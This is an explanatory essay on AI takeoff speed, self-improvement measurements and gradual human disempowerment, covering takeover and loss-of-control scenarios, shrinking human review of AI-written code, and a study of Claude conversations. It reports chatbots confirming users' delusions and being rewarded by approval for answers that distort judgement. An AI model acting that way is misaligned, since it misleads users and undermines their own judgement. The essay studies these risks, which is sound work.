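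By the usual definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence, claims that the singularity had begun were early. Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had said a month before that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028 (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*, 2026). Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that the models had pursued a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But if Vinge was right that people won't agree on when a soft takeoff starts, such claims will be hard to refute while it is happening.

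### The pace in 2026

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. It times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the experts took. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%.

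The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about twelve hours for the best system in early 2026. This 180-fold increase amounts to one doubling roughly every three months, compared with about every seven months before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, estimates that growth has risen from about threefold to about tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because companies will no longer be able to increase their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as steeply.

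A system with a twelve-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every twelve-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and that the experts timed on them know no more about the background than a new employee would. AI does worse on messier work. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent results by up to 20%, which moves a system's place on the trend by less than six weeks if horizons double every four months. The 16-hour limit matters more, because the best systems have reached it and the measure can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

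Epoch AI, another research group, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch's September 2026 figures show a rise of about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Both measures show a clear acceleration in 2024. Epoch's index has grown steadily since then, whereas in a runaway each year's gain would be larger than the last.

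Other results came earlier than forecasters expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) estimated that OpenAI's model could do tasks 15 to 40 minutes long without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because their test is near the limit of what it can measure.

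The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Shivam describes an earlier experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models were still much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue.

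### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Good's intelligence explosion takes more than a machine that can design better machines, and Cunningham and colleagues work out what else it requires. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. Let *E* be the percentage by which the yearly amount of new improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1%, while the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed:

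- if *E* is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles out unless people add researchers or chips;
- if *E* is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate;
- if *E* is above 1, the growth rate itself rises, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

*E* combines two effects. Past discoveries affect how hard new ones are to find, usually making them harder. Better algorithms also produce better AI, which speeds up the search for still better algorithms. Even with AI doing all the research, *E* could be below 1 if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

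Using Epoch's index, the economists calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves. On these figures, no self-sustaining acceleration is under way.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up algorithmic progress. If the supply of researchers and chips grows steadily, and the loop has a fraction *s* of the strength it needs to sustain itself, the model's equations imply that feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

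| Productivity gain per index point | Share of the required strength | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 13.5% | 0.9 | 10 times |
| 15% | 1 | Keeps accelerating |

The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially because Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. The 9% is also uncertain because it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for its staff was about 4 times. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), two METR economists who worked on it called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

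A shortage of chips might prevent a fast transition. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. More intelligent AI would choose experiments better but would still need chips to run them. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents to a problem increases repetition and waste.

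Cunningham and colleagues also consider AI that improves rapidly at AI research but not at much else. Progress inside AI companies could then accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed. If broader abilities caught up later, the public would see something close to the sudden jump Yudkowsky expects, although engineers would have seen it coming.

The pace also depends on what companies and governments decide. In July 2026, as Shivam reports, more than 1,100 researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, asked governments to prepare ways to slow development in case automated research moved too fast for institutions to keep up. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, a pace coordinated across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to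 admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can do this on its own, but a slower pace requires its rivals to slow down too. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who supported the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### AI first, interfaces later

Brain-computer interfaces are improving far more slowly than AI. Neuralink's cursor record rose by about 40% in a little over two years, while METR's time horizon grew 180-fold in about two. The comparison is partly unfair to Neuralink, because cursor speed has limited room for useful improvement. But even the number of neurons researchers can record at once, which has more room to grow, has historically doubled only every 7.4 years.

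People who predict a merger expect AI to come first. Kurzweil expects human-level AI 16 years before the merger is complete. Altman's remarks suggest 2028 for AI that does much of OpenAI's research and perhaps 2035 for high-bandwidth interfaces. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, counts an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" among the breakthroughs people will need to keep control of the world. On Altman's dates, that fusion would have to happen about seven years sooner to coincide with the AI.

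An interface would also have to be in wide use by then, but such devices are still experimental in the United States after 22 years of human trials. Christiano's slow takeoff might allow four or five years between the first obvious economic effects and superintelligence, which is barely enough time for one large clinical trial.

AI might design the interfaces itself, which could shorten the engineering, but testing whether an implant lasts a year would still take a year. The plan also needs a period in which AI is capable enough to solve neuroscience but not yet capable enough to take control. That period might last a few years in Christiano's scenario and might not exist in Yudkowsky's. If superintelligence arrives first, people can take their time over implants if it is aligned, but a merger would come too late to protect them if it is not.

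Relying on external AI is the only form of merger that can keep pace with advances in AI, because each new model reaches its users within days and requires no surgery. If superintelligent AI arrives soon, people are therefore likely to still have unaltered brains and to be in the habit of relying on chatbots for advice.

### Whether slower is safer

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that it would let people learn from mistakes. When users find a way around a chatbot's safety rules today, engineers can fix it in the next version. If a takeoff lasted only days, people might not get the chance to recover from the first serious flaw. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about institutions, which would have no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

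A slow takeoff has dangers of its own. It would probably leave several very capable AI systems competing, some of them badly aligned, and the safe ones would have to keep up. Any warnings it gave would also help only if people acted on them. Yudkowsky cites the Covid pandemic, when regulators didn't move much faster even though the waves were fairly predictable.

The benefit of extra time can be put in numbers. If AI's ability doubles every *T* years and people take *L* years to respond to a problem, AI will be 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable when the response takes effect. In this invented example, people always need two years to agree and act once they have noticed the problem:

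| Ability doubles every | Time to notice | Growth before the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 64 times |
| 1 year | None | 4 times |
| 4 years | None | 1.4 times |
| 4 years | 10 years | 8 times |

A slower transition is much safer if people notice what is happening just as quickly. In the last row they notice later, and the slow transition ends up worse than one four times as fast. This delay is plausible because people judge each change against what they have recently got used to. Altman describes this already happening, as AI abilities that amazed people soon become routine, and he finds it encouraging.

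Small changes are also harder to refuse. A hospital board would argue for a long time about whether to replace all its doctors next month. But if the board is deciding whether to give one more routine task to a system that has done the last twenty well, anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with adding this one.

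## How people could lose control without a takeover, since 2019

A hospital board that hands tasks to AI one at a time has to judge each step by something it can count, such as waiting times. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano argued that such handovers could end in catastrophe even if no AI tried to seize power.

The first part of the essay is about measurement. Engineers train an AI system by adjusting it to score higher on some measure. AI therefore makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and does less for aims that nobody can score. One of Christiano's examples is crime. Citizens want less of it, but the police can count only the crimes that people report. Suppose it costs £5,000 to prevent a burglary, while a more awkward reporting form costs £50 for each victim it deters from reporting one. A system trained to reduce the number of reports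 will make the form more awkward instead of preventing burglaries.

Officials could then survey victims directly, and corrections like this would work for a while. But every measure has gaps, and more capable systems find them sooner. Christiano expected people to fall behind eventually, in what he called a "slow-rolling catastrophe". They would still set targets and watch the figures improve, but could no longer steer towards anything the figures didn't measure.

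The argument is weaker where people can recognize a good result. For example, companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of whole answers, which cover far more than a crime statistic does. But a rating records only whether someone liked an answer, and people can like an answer that misleads them.

### Why institutions have served people

Christiano's essay explains how people could lose their grip on institutions that use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why those institutions ever served people in the first place. Their argument has six steps:

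1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though never completely.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose the second kind of influence and much of the first.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
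5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Much depends on the second step. No large economy or state has ever been able to do without people, so it is hard to tell how much of their good treatment of people comes from laws and elections and how much from needing them.

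### The economy

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People mostly produce things for one another. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, which would leave workers with few other jobs to move to. Companies have reasons to replace workers with AI, because they can copy an AI system at once but need years to train a specialist, and because AI systems don't require a minimum wage, safety rules or social security contributions. Even before AI replaces a skill, students and employers stop investing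 in it if they think it will soon be automated.

The paper also quotes a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then favour fully automated partners because deals with slower firms hold them up. These companies eventually form a closed "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, though this figure is his personal judgement and not the result of a calculation.

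People could lose influence without becoming poor, and growth figures would look healthy even if some did. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

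Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people from losing power. The paper cites an example from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed comfortable, however, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

### Culture

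Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how much harm they could do. A movement that ruined its followers tended to lose them, or healthier communities outcompeted theirs. AI could weaken this limit, because it can create cultural material, pass it on and respond to it.

A small early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small and people still did most of the spreading, but the character lasted partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

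Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of the change. Few people have a friend with unlimited patience, and AI companies can supply one cheaply. Human culture might even flourish as it becomes less important. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in.

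This part of the argument is the hardest to test because culture shapes what people want. If most people came to prefer AI companions, observers would disagree about whether those people had lost influence or just changed their minds. Ruth's ten upgrades raise the same problem, because she approves each one using values that the earlier ones have changed.

### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government that wanted a skilled workforce built schools, and one that wanted a large army had to offer its soldiers something in return. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If surveillance and weapons were automated, no one would be in a position to refuse.

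Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other income from abroad, show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Their rulers tend to collect little tax and face less pressure to give citizens a say in politics, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception, as it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, defend the country and staff its government offices, and AI could reduce all these needs at once.

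### A government that stops depending on wages

In a hypothetical country that taxes all income at 30%, people at first earn 60% of everything produced. AI firms later double the country's output but employ hardly anyone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits of AI firms | 0 | 1,500 |
| Other profits | 400 | 300 |
| Total tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
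| Extra tax if a training programme raises wages by 15% | 27 | 9 |
| Share of annual revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 8% | 2% |

Suppose the training programme costs 20 a year. Before the change it pays for itself, so even a finance minister who cares only about the budget will support it. Afterwards it loses 11 a year, and the same minister will cancel it. A general strike used to stop the whole economy, but now the AI firms keep running. If those firms threaten to move a tenth of their business abroad, the government risks losing 7.5% of its revenue, almost as much as it once lost when every worker stayed at home for a month.

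If the government spends its extra 300 on payments to households, they will have 440 to live on after tax, counting only wages and these payments, up from 420. But about two-thirds of their income will then come from a government that used to depend on them.

They can still vote, and this counts for a lot. Pensioners already receive more from many governments than they pay in, and politicians court them because they turn out at elections. But elections bind a government partly because officials and soldiers will enforce the result, and because cancelling one could halt work and tax payments. In the example, a strike has lost three-quarters of its force. If the government has also automated its offices and its army, voters must rely on it to respect a result it could safely ignore.

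### How one loss speeds up the next

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections carry harmful influence as well as corrections. For decades the tobacco industry spent its profits on changing both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to obtain looser rules, which would raise their profits further, and some of them already own the largest social media sites.

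Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. The payments in the invented country replace lost wages, but they make people dependent on the state. A government that polices AI-made propaganda gains power over what citizens read. If voters get more power over the government to balance this, whoever shapes their opinions gains more power too. All of this can happen without a plot, because managers, ministers and ordinary users each have their own reasons to rely more on AI.

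Such links are easy to miss at first because their effect starts small and grows. Suppose people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state both start at 100 and fall by 3% a year. Each would be at 74 after ten years and 54 after 20. If each also fell by an extra percentage point a year for every 10 points the other had lost, each would be at 63 after ten years and 26 after 20.

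### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has also argued that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to cope until a shock causes the society to collapse.

The main scenario in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement (MISTER). Each harm makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, people who no longer trust the news may ignore a genuine warning about a cyberattack, and a weakened society might not survive an attack that a healthy one could.

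Kasirzadeh's scenario consists of things that almost everyone would call harmful, and it ends with an event that nobody could overlook. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people could lose their influence while crime fell, public services improved and the economy grew, and there might never be a sudden breakdown.

The two accounts call for different remedies. Better computer security and emergency supplies would help against a collapse, but would not help citizens their government no longer needs. The dangers can still combine, because people with little influence would find it harder to get damage repaired.

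Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the two accounts as one kind of risk, the gradual loss of control. He compares it to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order set off a wave of selling by high-speed trading programs that erased almost $1 trillion from the American stock market. Over the years, traders had handed much of the market over to algorithms. The episode resembles Kasirzadeh's scenario more than Kulveit's, because a shock exposed a hidden weakness. It is also a mild precedent, because the drop and recovery together took less than half an hour and regulators introduced new trading halts within weeks.

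### What merging would change

If institutions treat people well because they need them, merging with AI might help people by keeping them useful. A company that could not run its AI systems without human partners would still have to pay those partners, and the government could still tax their wages.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, see a danger in teams of humans and AI. They expect people to compete with these teams before competing with AI alone. If the teams work faster than unaided people, customers and employers will choose them even if their work reflects their human members' values less well. More and more of the economy and culture will then drift away from what people value, although a person took part in every piece of work.

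The human members keep their influence if thinking differently would change the result, which is the same test as for the doctor and her adviser. An official who has merged with an AI may keep her title, salary and signature, but if she signs whatever the AI part proposes, her authority has passed to it.

An AI assistant could sway elections even if only a minority of voters followed its advice. In an electorate of 1,000 people, if 300 always vote as one assistant suggests, its candidate needs only 201 votes from the other 700 to win a majority. That candidate would therefore win with the support of just 29% of the other voters. Parties and newspapers have long had loyal followers too. The effect would be weaker if people used many different assistants, or if an assistant asked each voter about her own priorities before answering. It would be stronger if people merged with machines and everyone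 connected to the same few systems.

An implant would not change this test. A faster connection might let the official check more of the AI's proposals, but it might also make agreeing so easy that she stopped noticing when she did it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost influence in 1.5 million of the public's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They called people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A chat rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

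To protect privacy, AI models read the chats instead of people. A small model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The "severe" rating covered cases such as Claude confirming a user's delusions or a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
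| Severe signs that the user was vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with below 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users sent them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

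Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This supports Christiano's worry about measurement, because a company that trains its chatbot on approval may be rewarding some answers that harm people's judgement. Such conversations became more common in user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed.

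The true rates could be higher or lower than these low figures. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the headline figure. Some harm may also go uncounted, because users who later regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so independent teams should repeat the study with other chatbots.

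### Code that fewer people read

At software companies, researchers can observe what happens to human checking when AI does most of the production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The technology chief measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product.

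The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had not grown as fast. In the table, both the number of changes and the number of reviewers start at 100.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
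| Reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The last row follows from the others. Each reviewer still commented on about as many changes as before, but there were three times as many changes, so the number that went through without any human review rose about ninefold.

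This did no obvious damage, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Engineers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower damage, since their measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The company's own measure, merged pull requests, showed the gain in speed but not that people were reading less of the code.

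Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers are more confident that it raised output than they are about the size of the increase. The company had also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, which made it a more favourable setting for AI than a typical company.

Neither study measures gradual disempowerment. One covers a week of separate conversations with one chatbot, and the other covers a single company whose managers could quickly restore human review if they were willing to slow down. Neither examines the theory's main concern, which is whether companies need fewer workers or governments need fewer taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether elections still change policy. The employment evidence so far suggests an early stage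 at most, since nine in ten executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity.

### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out the public. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and they treat people as onlookers while society slides towards disaster. People have fought back before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

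Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose jobs depend on the industry might defend it as "AI-loyalists", and those who have lost work or independence might organise against it. The conflict would differ between regions, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He doubts that the same slow decline would happen everywhere.

He also argues that people respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. The prospect of superhuman AI could therefore provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity". In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers called for ways to slow AI development. Their appeal fits this idea, though it does not amount to a change in the direction of development.

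Resistance could make a large difference. If people in the calculation with two linked systems also push back, recovering 1% a year for every 10 points they have lost, this cancels the effect of the link, and their influence falls to 54 after 20 years. If they push back twice as hard, the decline slows and their influence levels off at about 70. The outcome depends on which feedback is stronger, which can't be determined from a scenario that includes only one of them.

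Jedlička somewhat overstates his case, because *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance. It considers protest, regulation and taxes on AI, and argues that these will probably fall short. Countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not, and a state with automated police could stop unrest before it spread. Jedlička's historical examples also support the paper's argument in one respect, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

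Timing also makes resistance harder. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers would then have the strongest reason to strike only after a strike could no longer stop the economy. Jedlička's point about expectations partly answers this, since people who see the collapse coming may act while they still have leverage, as the Hollywood writers did before AI had replaced them.

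Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a revolt could fail and strengthen those in power. If his objection is right, a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely, and violent conflict is another possible outcome.

### Would aligned AI warn people?

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment could happen only if alignment had failed, because an AI system that did what its users intended would detect the danger before they did, warn them, and help them prevent it.

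A warning is not enough to stop people from doing what harms everyone when each of them gains from it. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each one that replaces its staff gains £10 million but costs every company, including itself, £0.2 million through poorer customers and less stable politics. A company is £9.8 million better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But if all of them automate, each gains £10 million and loses £20 million, leaving it £10 million worse off. Even if a perfectly honest AI adviser explained this to every manager, they would each still have a reason to go ahead.

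However, the adviser could also propose an agreement under which all 100 companies keep some of their staff, and it could work out fair terms and check that everyone complies. People often fail to make such agreements because they take too long to negotiate and are hard to monitor, and capable AI could help with both. This is a serious reason for hope, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors. But they add that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

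The hope also depends on whose intentions the AI serves. A company's AI would follow the company's instructions, and in doing so could help make workers unnecessary. Citizens would need AI delegates about as capable as those of the largest firms, and people who had lost their wages might not be able to afford them. If users of other assistants resemble those who approved of Claude's more harmful conversations, they might also leave a delegate that told them they were relying on it too much and choose a more agreeable one.

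## What would make the transition irreversible

A citizen who dislikes her AI delegate can dismiss it, and a hospital can switch off its AI adviser, provided that each still has something to go back to. An irreversible change is one with no realistic way back, and what is realistic depends on who is trying:

- a person cannot undo a change if no help she can actually get would restore the ability, health or outlook she had before;
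- an institution cannot undo one if it has lost the staff, equipment or legal powers to work in any other way, and cannot replace them in time;
- a civilisation cannot undo one if no institution anywhere still has the means.

A loss of skill that is easy to repair in one place could become permanent if it happened across a whole civilisation at once. A hospital whose surgeons have forgotten an operation can hire a surgeon from another hospital, but not if surgeons at every hospital have forgotten it.

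### Low influence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability *Q* that they will keep or regain meaningful influence once a hazardous process has begun. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*.

Suppose two countries have handed most decisions to AI, and people's influence in both is 0.2. The first has kept trained officials and the right to cancel its contracts, so its *Q* is 0.9. The second has kept neither, so its *Q* is 0.1. Permanent loss of control is therefore nine times as likely in the second, even though people have the same influence in both today. These numbers are invented, since the paper offers no way to measure influence and estimates no probabilities.

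Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki want anyone who claims that a loss of control is permanent to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would stay closed. Low influence does not prove permanence, and neither does a low *Q*, because *Q* is a forecast. A failure to recover by some date does not prove it either, since a country that has gone fifty years without free elections may hold one in the fifty-first.

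Probably nobody could meet that standard in advance. It is more useful as a list of things to check, such as who could still do the work, who could order a change, and whether these people could act together. A society may keep its equipment and experts but be unable to organise them. The standard also suits civilisations better than individuals, because a loss of influence that lasts 60 years is permanent for a woman of 40, even if her grandchildren recover it.

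### How the way back closes

People forget skills they do not practise, but practice can usually restore them. Restoring a skill becomes harder once the last people who learned the job without AI retire. If students have already stopped learning the job, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there will be few people to replace those who retire and, later, few to teach the job.

Organisations also dismantle the old way of working because it costs money to keep. A hospital that has relied on automated records for ten years has little reason to store paper forms. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need. Retraining people would not be enough then, because they would lack the infrastructure and supplies to do the work.

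Dependence on one supplier is less visible. If two backup systems each fail 1% of the time, independently, both will be down 0.01% of the time. If both run in the same data centre, and its failures cause all of theirs, both will be down 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the number of safeguards less informative than what they depend on.

Competition makes it more expensive to stop using AI, even where people have kept their skills. Suppose AI adds 2% a year to a country's output. Giving it up would cost the country about 2% of its output after one year, 18% after ten years and about a third after twenty. Its rivals would keep their gains and might spend them on weapons.

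Finally, the people who could decide to reverse the transition may no longer want to. Ruth, the chemist who accepted ten upgrades, could have reversed each of them but saw no reason to.

### A model with two dates

The following model is an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from data. A country's capacity to run its essential services without AI starts at 100 and falls by 8% a year, as people retire or stop practising. Below 50, the country cannot keep its hospitals, power and water running without AI. After *t* years, capacity is

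100 × 0.92ᵗ

Capacity falls to 51.3 after eight years and 47.2 after nine, so the country loses the ability to manage without AI during the ninth year. People may not notice, because the AI is still working. Suppose serious harm becomes visible only in year twelve, when capacity is down to 36.8. The country then has a good reason to switch the systems off, but doing so would shut down its hospitals.

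Now suppose the country retrains people every year, which restores a fixed number of points after each year's loss.

| Points restored each year | Capacity after year 12 | Falls below 50 in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8 | Year 9 |
| 1 | 44.7 | Year 11 |
| 2 | 52.6 | Year 14 |
| 4 | 68.4 | Never |

Retraining that restores four points a year is enough because it replaces exactly what the country loses at the critical level of 50, where the 8% annual loss equals four points. Restoring even two points a year would leave capacity just above 50 when the harm appears, although the country would then have less than two years to act.

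The country can still recover after its capacity falls below 50. If, after year 12, it began restoring six points a year, it would be back above 50 in year 18, after depending on harmful systems for six more years. But the trainers may come from the same shrinking group of skilled people. If they can never restore more than 5% of the remaining capacity in a year, capacity will keep falling by at least 3% a year whatever the government decides.

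In the model, the harm appears only after the country has lost the capacity to turn back. If it had appeared in year six, capacity would have been 60.6 and the country could have turned back. An annual test of the services without AI would have given a warning much sooner, with results of 92, 85 and 78 in the first three years.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He advised relying less on prediction and preferring technologies in which people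 can find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, only partly applies to AI, because people have been predicting harm from it since Good's 1959 paper. But people disagree about which predictions to believe, and a government cannot guard against all of them, so it may still wait until harm is visible.

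### Do doctors lose the skill?

The 8% in the model is invented, and real measurements of skill loss are rare. The best-known come from the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors who had worked with AI then found precancerous growths less often without it. Four Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021, and after that the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

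*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes along each row can be compared with the Polish changes.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI on | With AI off, after exposure |
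|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with the AI switched on, the Polish doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI arrived. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall was also largest in the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced growths found per examination barely changed.

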